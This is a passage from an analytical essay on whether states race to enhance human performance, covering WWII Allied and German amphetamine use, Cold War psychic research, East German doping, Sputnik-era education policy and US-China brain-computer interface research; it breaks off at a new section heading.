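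Roland Winfield, an RAF doctor, went on operations with the crews he was studying. He flew with Coastal Command in 1941, then on twenty Bomber Command sorties, which he reported on in September 1942. He found that bomber crews were most vulnerable on the way home, when the excitement of the attack had passed and they were tempted to relax. The RAF had given them caffeine tablets since the start of the war, but these often had little effect. Benzedrine kept the crews alert, and Winfield thought it especially useful for gunners. He believed that crews could take it on every operation for six months without harm, far beyond Bartlett's limit of once a week.

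These field trials were weak evidence. They were single-blind, so the crews didn't know whether they had taken Benzedrine or a dummy tablet, but Winfield did, and his expectations could have influenced his observations. He also couldn't measure whether the drug helped more bombers return. Bomber Command lost about one aircraft in every twenty-five sorties in 1942, so twenty flights were far too few to show a difference, and Winfield would probably have died in any crash and been unable to report it.

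### Aggression or wakefulness?

In *Medical science and the military* (2011), the historian Nicolas Rasmussen argues that the tests of amphetamine gave no solid grounds for approving it and came too late to be decisive anyway. By his account, military men in Britain and America judged the drug by its effect on mood, and they liked it because it increased confidence, aggression and morale.

Some of Winfield's observations support Rasmussen. Durham recounts that on one flight the pilot suddenly dived below the clouds into heavy anti-aircraft fire to "press home the attack", and scored a direct hit. The pilot's determination impressed Winfield. The navy's shipwreck committee openly valued the drug's effect on mood, and proposed putting tablets in lifeboats partly to raise survivors' spirits.

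For the RAF, however, Pugh argues that wakefulness mattered more. In the same report by Winfield, he finds at least as much interest in keeping crews awake on the return flight. Harold Whittingham, the RAF's medical chief, recommended approval based on evidence that the drug prevented sleep and stopped performance from getting worse. Official guidance in 1943 treated the change in mood as a danger, warning crews that they might feel "on top of things" while making all sorts of mistakes. This warning makes it unlikely that the RAF mainly wanted the drug to make pilots bolder.

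Pugh also collected recollections from veterans, nearly all of whom described "wakey-wakey pills" as a way to stay awake. This evidence is less convincing because the men were looking back over sixty or seventy years, and Pugh acknowledges that people remember emotions poorly and that some interviewers made their disapproval of drugs obvious. The RAF had also told crews to expect wakefulness, which may have shaped what they noticed. At least one doctor told crews to take the tablets half an hour before reaching the target. That timing is consistent with staying awake for the flight home, but the drug would also have begun to act during the attack.

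Pugh is more convincing than Rasmussen about why the RAF approved Benzedrine. The RAF made its decision about two months after Winfield's bomber report, which doesn't fit Rasmussen's claim that the science came too late. Rasmussen is more convincing about the quality of the evidence. Commanders may also have had motives that they didn't write down.

The disagreement bears on whether armies copied each other. Allied sources described German troops as "heavily drugged, fearless and berserk", so an officer who wanted more aggressive troops had a German example to follow. But he could have chosen stimulants to keep his gunners awake over the North Sea even if Pervitin had never existed.

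### How much the German example counted

Germany's use of stimulants probably sped up British research. Rasmussen and another historian, Richard Davenport-Hines, think it drew the attention of Britain's armed forces to the drugs, and Pugh confirms this for the navy. Without the German example, Mellanby might not have written to the navy's doctors when he did, and Mackworth might not have gone to Scapa Flow.

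German use seems to have mattered much less in the RAF's decision to lift its ban. By late 1942 Bomber Command had its own urgent reasons for lifting it. Heavy losses regularly threatened its ability to operate. Since April its heavy bombers had flown without a second pilot, so most pilots had nobody to relieve them on a long night flight. One bomber group later reported that tiredness contributed to much higher losses on the way home.

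Some British crews took Benzedrine without official permission. Winfield noticed "surreptitious" use beginning in 1941, and one junior officer tried to invent a chocolate bar containing Benzedrine for airmen who came down in the sea. In May 1941, before the navy had any policy, the doctor on HMS *Norfolk* gave Benzedrine from his private stock to the admiral, the captain and several others during the pursuit of the German battleship *Bismarck*. They slept for about half an hour in five days. Rasmussen thinks unofficial use pushed the Air Ministry to take a position, while Pugh finds too little evidence to say how much it mattered. In either case, the pressure came from tired British crews.

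Germany's use of Pervitin even gave British officials a reason to hesitate. British newspapers used words like "drugged" and "doped" to present German soldiers as immoral. Saundby had already worried in September 1939 that the word "drug" might give the enemy material for propaganda. Press condemnation of Pervitin would have made it more embarrassing to admit that British airmen were taking something similar.

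The evidence of copying is weaker for the United States. Durham writes that the Allies assumed stimulants had helped Germany win its early victories, and that both Britain and America responded with field tests. That suggests some imitation at the start, but it doesn't show why American commanders later issued the drug by the million.

### The leader cuts back

American military intelligence also followed what the Germans thought of their own drug. On 5 November 1942, the month the RAF lifted its ban, it published the U.S. War Department's *Memorandum on the Use of Benzedrine and Methedrine in War* (1942). According to the memorandum, German reports were enthusiastic in the second half of 1941, but warnings appeared towards the end of that year, and by early 1942 the reports tended to be "definitely against" the drug except under rigid control. The rest of the memorandum explained how to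 use Benzedrine, following British medical advice.

The British knew about the change too. In July or August 1942, the Admiralty told Churchill's office that German forces were restricting amphetamines because troops had used them indiscriminately. The Admiralty still thought Benzedrine would be useful if properly handled, and that its own rules were probably too cautious. The Allies therefore expanded their use of amphetamines while believing that Germany, the supposed leader, was cutting back.

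It is less certain how far Germany cut back. Durham thinks it had largely abandoned methamphetamine by 1941, when the government classified Pervitin as a dangerous narcotic, but the American memorandum describes enthusiasm later that year. Facts and Details' *History of Amphetamines and Methamphetamines*, a rather weak source, puts production at about 7.5 million tablets in 1941, 9 million in both 1942 and 1943, and 8 million in 1944. If these figures are right, Germany made far fewer tablets in all of 1941 than it had issued in three months of 1940, but it was still making them in 1944. Britain ordered about 28 million tablets between August 1942 and June 1943 for lifeboats and survival kits alone. Its armed forces bought an estimated 72 million during the war, and American forces bought about as many.

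British doctors also recommended something close to "rigid control". The rules in the memorandum limited Benzedrine to emergencies that should end within twelve hours, put a medical officer in charge, and forbade commanders to hand it out indiscriminately to large groups of troops. The two sides thus moved towards similar rules, Germany by restricting a drug its soldiers had used freely and Britain by permitting one it had banned.

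Historians disagree about why Germany changed its rules. Rasmussen takes the change as evidence that the drug caused problems, while Stephen Snelders and Toine Pieters attribute it to social and legal pressure within Germany. Either way, German officials tightened control during the invasion of the Soviet Union, when they should have most feared losing an advantage.

### Testing the premises

The case gives the argument's conclusion some support, since the major armies on both sides ended up issuing stimulants, including Japan's, which issued methamphetamine under the name Philopon. But on both sides, crews could now fight through the night in bombers, tanks and ships, and they couldn't stay awake for as long as the machines kept running. Armies with the same problem and access to similar drugs could easily have started issuing stimulants without copying each other.

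There is good evidence for premise 2, that rivals will notice. The British learned of Pervitin within months and later heard about the German restrictions. The evidence for premise 1, that enhancement gives an advantage, is only moderate. The drug probably helped exhausted people stay alert, but no trial showed that it won battles, and Bartlett found no gain in normal performance.

Premise 3, that rivals cannot tolerate falling behind, has the least support. Britain was fighting for survival against an enemy that it knew was using the drug, yet the RAF refused to approve it for more than two years. In the earlier game, *p*, the estimated probability that the rival has a programme, was effectively 1, far above any threshold. A state that holds back despite this must expect the drug to harm it more than falling behind would. Freeman made a similar argument when he predicted that pilots on Benzedrine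 would break down sooner.

However, the RAF risked little by refusing Benzedrine, because the decision was easy to reverse. The drug was already on sale in Britain, so the RAF could have issued it quickly if Pervitin had begun to help the Luftwaffe win air battles. The Air Ministry might have been much more frightened of a technology that took twenty years to copy.

The war can't test premise 4, that nobody can trust an agreement to hold back, because neither side proposed one.

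### Stimulants since 1945

The West and East German armies both stocked Pervitin until the end of the Cold War, according to *Meth Mouth*, a dentistry paper. The Wehrmacht's experience with the drug, which both states inherited, could explain this as easily as their rivalry could.

The US Air Force waited until 1960 to approve amphetamine for its strategic bomber crews and until 1962 for its tactical pilots. Cornum, Caldwell and Cornum (1997), in *Stimulant Use in Extended Flight Operations*, attribute the second decision to the boredom and fatigue of flying alone on long deployments. They also write that American troops reportedly had no access to the drug in the Second World War, which conflicts with the evidence from Tarawa and D-Day. Control was sometimes poor, and one helicopter pilot recalled that stimulants were available "like candy" in Vietnam. In the 1991 Gulf War, 65% of the fighter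 pilots who answered a survey had taken amphetamine on the flight out, and more than 60% of users called it "essential" to their missions.

In March 1991, just after that war, the Air Force's chief of staff banned the pills. Cornum and colleagues attributed the ban partly to ignorance and partly to politics. Leaders feared addiction, worried that commanders would use pills instead of letting crews rest, and didn't want the press to accuse them of a double standard while the government was fighting drug use at home. Cornum and colleagues wanted the ban lifted, and cited simulator tests of helicopter pilots who had missed a night's sleep. The pilots flew progressively worse on a placebo, but with a low dose of dextroamphetamine they flew as well as they did when rested.

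The ban shows that an air force can give up a drug its pilots value even if its rivals haven't promised to do the same. It didn't last, and by 2002 American pilots were taking the pills again over Afghanistan. But Cornum and colleagues had argued for bringing the pills back because tired pilots crash, and mentioned foreign armies' use only as history.

Modafinil, which acts more selectively on the parts of the brain that regulate sleep, has since come into military use alongside amphetamines. According to the Jerusalem Post, it appeals to military aviators because the older stimulants can cause a rapid heartbeat, irritability and a sharp fall in judgement as they wear off. All the US services now allow dextroamphetamine for some aircrew, and the Air Force also allows modafinil, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation*. A flight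 surgeon may prescribe a limited quantity once the unit commander has authorised it, and is expected to monitor the aviators and collect unused pills. The services also authorise sleeping pills such as temazepam and zolpidem, which the flight surgeon can prescribe to help pilots sleep after a mission.

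## Did Cold War rivals race to improve human abilities?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet agencies paid for research on telepathy and clairvoyance, which probably don't exist. In sport, East Germany secretly gave its athletes steroids that worked very well. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched a satellite that anyone with the right radio could hear, and the launch helped persuade the US Congress to pay for better teaching. Comparing these contests helps separate the effect of a real advantage from the effect of merely believing in one.

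### Psychic research

Soviet scientists were studying telepathy in Leningrad by the early 1920s, but had largely stopped by the end of the 1930s. *Paranormal Phenomena* (Van Dyke and Juncosa, 1973), a RAND Corporation briefing for the Pentagon's research agency, traces the revival of this research to two French magazine articles, which claimed that the US Navy had exchanged telepathic messages with its submarine *Nautilus*. The US government denied this, and RAND's confidential sources supported the denial.

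Soviet researchers took the *Nautilus* story seriously. In April 1960 the physiologist Leonid Vasiliev told leading Soviet scientists that the Americans were testing telepathy on submarines and that Soviet work must resume, according to *Significance of Parapsychology in the USSR* (1972), part of a classified US intelligence report. An American magazine exposed the story as a fabrication in 1963, and the Soviet press printed extracts. Yet Soviet researchers were still asking American visitors about the experiments in the early 1970s. The story probably wasn't the only cause of the revival. *Unconventional research in USSR and Russia* (Kernbach, 2013) dates the second wave of Soviet work from 1955, before the articles came out. Vasiliev had also run telepathy experiments under Stalin, so the American threat gave him an argument for work he already wanted to do.

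The Americans then reacted to the Soviets in much the same way. The 1972 intelligence report estimated that the Soviets spent 13 to 21 million dollars a year on parapsychology, and it urged the United States to investigate the subject fully. Its sources included a popular book on psychic research behind the Iron Curtain and an astrologer who feared that Soviet spies would soon leave their bodies to steal American secrets.

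That April, the physicist Russell Targ had told CIA staff about Soviet experiments, and the agency's analysts had seen films of Soviet subjects apparently moving objects by thought. *Parapsychology in Intelligence* (Kress, 1977), a review by the CIA officer who managed the research, reports that by October the agency had paid for an $874 demonstration, another $2,500 of work and a $50,000 project at the Stanford Research Institute, where Targ worked with Harold Puthoff. Puthoff instead recalls, in Reason's *Psychic Soldiers, Mind Readers, and Dolphin Drones* (2026), that the CIA came to him and said the Soviets were doing similar research.

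Van Dyke and Juncosa checked the reported Soviet budget of 12 to 20 million roubles against the average cost of Soviet research, which was 2,700 roubles per employee in 1968. The budget would have paid for about four to seven thousand full-time staff, or two or three hundred at each of the twenty centres that some Americans had reported. No Western visitor had seen anything close to that. Van Dyke and Juncosa judged the visible Soviet effort about equal to the American one. They also warned that a real American programme might lead Soviet officials to spend more.

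In the assurance game, Soviet secrecy meant that the American estimate of *p*, the probability of a rival programme, could easily rise but hardly ever fall with later evidence. Around 1968 Soviet newspapers attacked parapsychology as fraudulent, and contacts with Western researchers shrank. *Soviet and East European Parapsychology Research* (1977), a CIA assessment, cites reports that the bad press was camouflage. It concludes that a secret programme existed and was "moderately large" by American standards, though its results were unknown. It adds that the Soviets had "probably" completed more of the critical experiments. MuckRock's *CIA feared a widening "psychic gap" with the Soviets* quotes a US Army intelligence report that contains almost the same passage without the word "probably".

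The American work concentrated on remote viewing, in which a person tries to describe a distant place or a hidden object. In one test Kress ran, a viewer named Pat Price received the coordinates of a secret Soviet research site. He drew a huge crane, which the site did have, but did not mention its four tall derricks. When Kress asked about them, Price said they were gone. Later photographs showed all four, two of them partly dismantled. Most of what Price reported was wrong or impossible to check.

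In the memoir *Star Gate*, May, a later director who defends the programme, puts its total cost at over 20 million dollars between 1972 and 1995, or roughly a million a year. May credits one viewer with drawing a distinctive park and cathedral in Padua, the city where Italian police rescued a kidnapped American general in 1982.

The CIA commissioned an outside review, the American Institutes for Research's *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995). In a typical experiment, a viewer described a photograph that she couldn't see, and a judge ranked five photographs by how well they fitted the description. The judge picked the right one more often than chance would predict. But the experimenters kept using the same viewers, judge and photographs, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether the correct picks came from psychic ability or from a quirk of the judging. Of the two outside experts,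 the statistician Jessica Utts thought the evidence established psychic ability, and the psychologist Ray Hyman did not.

The reviewers were much clearer that the programme had not been useful. The viewers' reports were vague and inconsistent, and no agency had ever used them to guide an operation. The viewers also admitted sometimes changing their reports to fit what they already knew about a target. The government closed the programme that year. It had not asked the reviewers to examine the intelligence on Soviet research, so they never tested the belief that had helped start the programme.

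Researchers on both sides cited the other side's work, so this was a race of sorts. *Mind Blown* (Drummond, 2025) also finds that American agencies developed programmes similar to those they believed the Soviets had. But neither government acted as if it had to win. The CIA ended its programme in 1977, the same year its analysts judged the Soviet one to be larger. Soviet motives are harder to establish because few Soviet documents are public.

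### East German steroids

East Germany's steroids gave its athletes a large, measurable advantage in strength and speed, though not in thinking. *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) describes the doping using secret files that survived the fall of the regime. In 1968 a female shot-putter who had trained for almost 14 years began taking two tablets a day of Oral-Turinabol, a steroid made by a state-owned company. Within eleven weeks she was putting the shot about two metres further. Medals were an easy way for a country of 17 million people to gain prestige, and from 1972 East Germany ranked near the superpowers in the Olympic medal table.

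In October 1974 a commission of East Germany's ruling party made doping an official part of athletes' training and a state secret. Doctors and coaches then gave drugs to more than 2,000 athletes a year. Iron Curtain Project's *How East and West Germany abused and drained their athletes* puts the total at about 15,000. Some were girls of 14 or younger, whose coaches told them the tablets were vitamins and watched them take them. The steroids deepened women's voices and made their bodies more masculine, and some athletes needed surgery for the side effects. The doctors recorded this damage but kept giving the drugs. Athletes who knew what the pills were could refuse them only by giving up top-level sport.

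Athletes in other countries also took steroids, but East Germany hadn't introduced them to the drugs. Many American strength athletes were already using steroids by 1966. Franke and Berendonk argue that the spectacular results among East German women then led women elsewhere to take steroids, including in West Germany and the United States.

There is less evidence that governments responded with their own programmes. The Soviet Union came closest. In 2016 *The New York Times* published a 1983 plan by Soviet sports officials to give steroids to track athletes preparing for the Los Angeles Olympics. Neither West Germany nor the United States ever ran a compulsory national scheme, though a West German federal institute paid for research on steroids and testosterone. In the West, athletes, coaches and doctors did most of the copying.

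### The athlete's game

An athlete may feel pressure to dope whatever her government does. Suppose two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth 10. If both are clean, each has an even chance, worth 5. An athlete who dopes alone wins nine times out of ten, and doping costs 2 in damage to her health. A's payoff comes first:

| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays clean | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
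| A dopes | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both athletes end up with 3 instead of 5.

Now suppose that testers catch each doper with a probability of 20%. An athlete who fails a test forfeits the prize and serves a ban that costs her 10. Doping against a clean rival is now worth 0.8 × 9 − 2 − 0.2 × 10, or 3.2:

| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays clean | 5, 5 | 2.8, 3.2 |
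| A dopes | 3.2, 2.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Each athlete now does better by staying clean, even if she is sure the other is doping. With these numbers, a detection rate of 11% would be enough. If dopers lost the prize but served no ban, the rate would have to be above 22%. Inspectors could likewise detect violations of an agreement between states, but a sports federation can also punish the cheats it finds.

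East Germany tried to keep its athletes' doping from being detected. For years testers took samples mainly at competitions, so athletes could stop taking steroid tablets in time and switch to testosterone injections, which no test could detect until the early 1980s. A state laboratory, which the International Olympic Committee had accredited to catch dopers, also tested every athlete before travel to an event with drug controls, and those who would have failed stayed home. If such precautions cut the chance of detection from 20% to 2%, doping against a clean rival is worth 6.6, and the dilemma returns.

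### How well testing has worked

Testers have often missed most of the doping. They reported no positive tests at the 1980 Moscow Olympics, but a laboratory in Cologne re-examined the samples and found signs of testosterone doping in 7.1% of those from women.

Surprise tests outside competition seem to have worked better. After sports authorities introduced some in 1989, results in women's throwing events fell sharply. The longest women's javelin throw of 1996 was more than 10 metres short of the 1988 world record. Testing can't explain the whole decline, because the East German state, which had produced many of the best throwers, collapsed at almost the same time.

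At the 2011 world athletics championships, about 0.5% of the tests were positive. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed athletes there with a method that concealed whether any individual had admitted to doping, and estimated that about 44% had doped in the past year. Careless answers may have inflated this figure, but even if the true rate was a quarter as high, the tests caught very few of the dopers.

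Russia showed how a state can defeat drug testing when it controls the laboratory. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night, and security officers helped swap them for clean urine. Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer who investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency, concluded in 2016 that more than 1,000 Russian athletes in over 30 sports had been involved in or benefited from the wider scheme. Insiders, including the laboratory's former director, exposed it. As a penalty, Russians had to compete without their flag at three Olympics. No other government is known to have responded with its own doping programme. Anti-doping agencies in several countries instead called for Russia to be excluded.

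The Enhanced Games, a commercial competition founded in 2023 with its first games set for May 2026 in Las Vegas, allow performance-enhancing drugs under medical supervision. Without a ban, the athletes face the same incentives as in the game without testing. If supervision halves the harm from doping, each gets 4 when both dope, which is more than 3 but less than the 5 they would get if both stayed clean. World Aquatics, which governs swimming, adopted a rule in 2025 that lets it exclude people who take part in such events. Swimmers who want a contest without drugs can therefore still have one, provided the ordinary tests work.

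### Sputnik and American schools

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Many American politicians blamed their country's schools for falling behind. Eleven months later President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about a billion dollars of education spending over four years.

The act offered cheap loans to college students and cancelled up to half the debt of those who became schoolteachers. It helped schools buy equipment for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. It also paid for graduate fellowships, university language centres, and tests and counsellors to identify able pupils.

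Some of this would probably have happened without Sputnik. Senator Lister Hill, one of the act's sponsors, had long supported federal aid to education, but earlier bills had failed. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of Hill's committee, later recalled urging him to present education as a matter of defence. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had started work on a new school physics course in 1956, a year before the launch.

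The Soviet Union didn't respond in kind either. In December 1958, Nikita Khrushchev's government reformed its schools by adding manual work for pupils and giving preference to university applicants who had held jobs. By Huntington's test of mutual reaction, this was hardly a race in schooling, although it was part of a race in missiles and space.

American politicians had also misjudged the Soviet Union. They often heard that it was training two or three times as many scientists and engineers a year as the United States. The historian David Kaiser has traced this claim to careful studies, whose numbers others repeated without the warnings. The Soviet lead was mostly in engineering, and many of the students were taking correspondence courses.

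The Soviet lead in satellites also had little to do with schools. The Soviet Union reached orbit first largely because it had built a very powerful rocket to carry heavy nuclear warheads. The US Army could probably have launched a small satellite in 1956 if the government had let it try.

The act's effect is hard to measure. More than 1.5 million students borrowed under it in its first decade. American college enrolment roughly doubled in the 1960s, from 3.6 million to 7.5 million, and the number of doctorates awarded each year tripled to about 30,000. Meanwhile, though, baby boomers were reaching college age, families were getting richer, and Congress passed a much larger education act in 1965. The political scientist Deondra Rose argues that the loans especially helped women, who had found it harder to get other financial support. The act almost certainly enabled some people to study who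 otherwise couldn't have, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

Some of the training was wasted. Kaiser writes that the number of new American physicists grew until the early 1970s, when defence spending fell and jobs disappeared. At one placement meeting in 1971, about a thousand applicants competed for 53 jobs. Most of them could still use their mathematics in another career, whereas an athlete can't undo liver damage from doping.

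### When a race leaves people better off

In all three contests, people saw or heard of a rival's result and guessed at its cause. The psychic researchers guessed worst because they had only rumours and films to go on. Without visible results, nobody could prove that the Soviet programme had failed, but no president faced widespread news reports of Soviet psychic successes either. This may explain why a mistaken belief kept a small programme going for 23 years without making it a large one.

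Sputnik and the East German medals put far more pressure on rivals because the public could see them. But the public couldn't see what had produced these successes. Western swimmers could lose to East German girls for years without proof of what the girls were taking, and Congress could hear about a satellite and conclude that American children needed more physics. Rivals may therefore respond to a visible success by copying something that had little to do with it.

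The mistake about Soviet schools did much less harm than it might have, because teaching is useful whether or not a rival is ahead. A pupil who learned calculus benefited, as did her future employers, even if the Soviet Union had fewer good engineers than Congress feared. Foreign scientists, including Soviet ones, could also read much of the research that American graduates later published.

The number of Olympic medals, by contrast, is fixed, so doping by every team only makes the athletes less healthy. A government unsure what its rival is doing therefore takes less risk by choosing a response that would be worthwhile even if the rival had no programme. Better teaching usually meets that standard. A cognitive enhancer would meet it only if it helped healthy people enough to justify its side effects.

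## Are the United States and China racing to enhance minds now?

Most recent warnings of an enhancement race are about the United States and China. Both governments fund brain research, and each regards the other as its main rival, but they could be running similar programmes for separate reasons. Better evidence of a race would be each side citing the other's work to justify its own, spending rising in response, healthy people being enhanced, and either military regularly using an enhancement. This evidence is harder to establish for China than for the United States because China publishes so little about its military research.

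### Chinese military writing

In *Minds at War*, Kania (2020) surveyed the writings of officers and scientists in China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Many of them expect AI to make battles so fast and complicated that commanders will need help to keep up. Some want China to achieve "cognitive dominance" over its enemies. He Fuchu, a general known for his research in genomics, predicted that the human brain would "become a new combat space".

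Cognitive dominance also covers propaganda on social media, deepfakes and other ways to mislead or demoralise an enemy, and much of it has nothing to do with making Chinese soldiers cleverer. Kania lists four directions for Chinese military brain research: monitoring the brain, modulating it, damaging it and improving it. She does report Chinese interest in using modafinil and magnetic brain stimulation to improve soldiers' performance.

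American programmes have influenced Chinese ones. According to Kania, China launched its national brain science programme, the China Brain Project, in 2016 in response to the American BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama had announced three years earlier. The PLA was also concerned when DARPA opened a Biological Technologies Office. In 2016 a student at the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences wrote a doctoral dissertation on how to evaluate technologies that enhance human performance. The student named the gene-editing tool CRISPR as one of three main technologies and argued that China must "grasp the initiative".

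The China Brain Project is the clearest case of one country reacting to the other, but the reaction was mostly in civilian science. Its leading designer said it had two wings, brain science and the overlap between brain science and AI. Europe and Japan also started large brain projects in 2013 and 2014, and they had no military rivalry driving them. China's Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, appears to have started a military brain project too, but Kania gives no budget for it. The dissertation is much weaker evidence, because a student can write one even if no programme follows. Kania takes it as a sign of interest and thinks practical use is still distant.

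Chinese interest also began before the American programmes that are supposed to have provoked it. A professor at a PLA medical university published *War for Biological Dominance* in 2010. A team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had been working on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) for more than 20 years when Kania wrote. These researchers already wanted to do the work, though American programmes may have helped them win money and attention, much as the *Nautilus* story helped Vasiliev revive Soviet research on telepathy.

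### American claims about China

In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then US director of national intelligence, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that China had run tests on members of the PLA in the hope of developing soldiers with "biologically enhanced capabilities". Ratcliffe had access to secret intelligence, so the claim deserves some weight. But he didn't say what the Chinese had tested, on how many soldiers or with what result. His description would fit either a trial of modafinil on tired pilots or an attempt to edit soldiers' genes. His article also argued that China was the greatest threat to the United States, and China's foreign ministry dismissed it as lies.

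In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, published its main report, urging the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years to stay ahead of China in biotechnology. The executive summary mentions "super soldiers" only as part of an imagined future. The report is therefore good evidence that Americans cite the prospect of Chinese enhancement as a reason to spend money, but it offers none that China has enhanced anyone.

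The Belfer Center's brief of October 2025 goes further and suggests that the United States should monitor and match China's advances over the next decade. Yet its most alarming passages describe possible future events. China could challenge American superiority if it succeeds in fielding enhanced units. The United States may face pressure to close the gap if, for instance, PLA units are widely reported to be using performance-enhancing drugs or brain-controlled drones in exercises. The brief also acknowledges that the United States leads in the underlying research.

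The brief's sources on China include Kania's article, a 2019 post on a US Army blog and a *Taipei Times* editorial about Chinese "super soldier" research. The brief cites the blog post for the prediction that China could lead the world in biological enhancement by 2030. It cites the editorial, published eight days after Ratcliffe's article, for the statement that others see China as free of ethical constraints. The editorial and the brief probably rest partly on Ratcliffe's article, though someone who read all three might think they had confirmed one another.

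DARPA's stated reasons are less clearly about China. In a slide presentation, DARPA's biology office says it wants to win against "pacing threats", a phrase that Pentagon officials normally use for China. But the agency justified N3, one of its main BCI programmes, by the speed of future warfare. I-Connect007's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* quotes the programme's manager, Al Emondi, who feared that AI, unmanned systems and cyber operations would make conflicts too fast for humans to manage with current technology.

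Emondi gives almost the same reason as PLA writers. The United States and China may be responding to a common problem, as armies were when they turned to stimulants in the Second World War. If so, each would probably have started some of this research without the other.

### Do the budgets react?

In a race, spending on one side should rise when the other side's programme grows. The best American figures are for the BRAIN Initiative, which NSCEB calls the government's primary source of funding for neurobiology. In a September 2026 paper on BCIs, the commission's staff warn that this funding has fallen by about 50% in three years. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the figures up to 2025, and SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), from the Society for Neuroscience, gives those for 2026. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

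| Fiscal year | Regular funding | Cures Act funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The initiative's funding did fall by half from 2023 to 2025, but it rose by a third in 2026. China explains neither change. The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, fixed how much extra money the initiative would get each year until 2026. That schedule accounts for the whole fall after 2023 and for $104 million of the $108 million increase in 2026.

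Congress cut the regular funding by 238 million dollars in 2023, when the extra money jumped, and then kept it almost flat while the extra money ran down. Members could have filled the gap if they had thought they were losing a race in brain science.

They now face a similar choice, because the Cures Act money ends after fiscal 2026, leaving a gap of $195 million. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked for $468 million for 2027. Jennifer French, who chairs the coalition behind the letter, defended the money as a source of future treatments. Congress had still not settled 2027 science funding in November 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

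The BRAIN Initiative is a civilian programme, so its budget is weak evidence of what the Pentagon is doing. DARPA's budget is more relevant but hard to interpret. HigherGov's *Warfighting Performance* lists a request of $278.1 million for that budget line in fiscal 2026. The line pays for biologically based materials and biomedical technology as well as work on soldiers' performance, and the total doesn't show how much goes to memory, attention or alertness. The request also absorbed projects from other budget lines, so an increase on earlier years wouldn't prove that DARPA was spending more on enhancement. The Belfer Center puts biotechnology research at under 4% of DARPA's total budget in 2024, and criticizes Congress for not consistently funding biotechnology as a strategic priority.

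Chinese spending figures are worse. The Belfer Center estimates that the China Brain Project costs between $0.5 billion and $7 billion, a range too wide for anyone to detect a response to an American programme. The military brain project has no published budget.

### Research on healthy people

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, looked for Chinese research that could take brain-computer interfaces beyond medicine. They worked mainly at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. They started with 1,562 papers from 2020 to 2022 and asked two experts whether each showed "current or potential use" for enhancing cognition. After following up co-authors and references, they had 663 relevant papers and 114 patents.

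These numbers include potential uses, so they measure the size of a field that might one day produce enhancement. Many of the papers don't try to enhance anyone. Most of the research used electrodes on the scalp to read brain signals. Common aims were to help people communicate without moving, to detect emotions, and to monitor attention or fatigue. A headset that detects a driver's fatigue might prevent an accident without making the driver more alert.

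The two experts largely agreed on what scalp electrodes can do. Jennifer Wang compared recording through the skull to listening to a concert through walls. Max Riesenhuber called brain control of drones by healthy people "gimmicks at this point", because people control drones much better with their hands. He was more impressed by Chinese work on flexible electrodes, recording chips and automated implantation. He thought this work was highly likely to lead soon to implants that needed less surgery and carried far more information, perhaps more than people can convey with their hands.

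Hannas and colleagues conclude that China has realistic ways to achieve BCI-enabled enhancement. That may be true in the long run, but their evidence mostly concerns better ways to read the brain. They also left out military applications, so the study can't show how much the PLA is doing. Only 24 of the 663 papers had a first author from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, although the university may publish only part of its work. American scientists co-wrote 50 of the papers, more than scientists from any other foreign country. That much open collaboration would be strange if both governments saw the field as a race for military secrets.

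Some Chinese companies do want to enhance healthy people. NeuraMatrix, founded in 2019, openly aims to augment people's cognitive power by merging human and artificial intelligence, and the founder of NeuroXess has similar hopes. Elon Musk has said much the same about Neuralink, his American BCI company. Chinese officials have given such aims some support. In February 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines that allow research on BCIs that regulate healthy people's attention, sleep or memory, if the research is strictly controlled and the benefits are clear.

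These are plans, and the best public demonstrations still involve patients. In Xinhua's *China-developed BCI enables mind-controlled chess match* (2026), two people with spinal cord injuries play Chinese chess from cities more than 800 kilometres apart. They use their implants to move the pieces, not to improve their play. One moves pieces on a virtual board, and the other uses a robotic glove to move real ones.

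The Pentagon has been at least as open as China about wanting BCIs for healthy soldiers. In 2019 DARPA announced that six teams would develop wearable interfaces for "able-bodied service members" under its N3 programme. The possible uses included controlling cyber defences and swarms of drones. In 2026 the agency began recruiting researchers for a successor, Firefox, which would shine light into the brain and detect the tiny movements that nerve cells make when they fire. DARPA's invitation to researchers, *Proposer Day*, says its optical system has already recorded neural signals in people.

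A useful device is still some way off. DARPA says that current experimental models have a single sensor channel and produce more data than ordinary computers can easily handle. Its Firefox programme would spend 36 months developing scanners that read several brain regions at once and faster ways to process the signals. Even if it succeeds, the technology will only read the brain. In its description of the programme, DARPA presents Firefox as a way to avoid brain surgery and mentions no rival.

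The US Air Force also has a smaller project with the company Neurable. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that the Air Force will spend 1.2 million dollars studying whether headphones with electrodes can track cognitive fitness, roughly as a smartwatch tracks physical fitness. This is monitoring too, and it might help a commander decide who needs sleep.

### What the armed forces use

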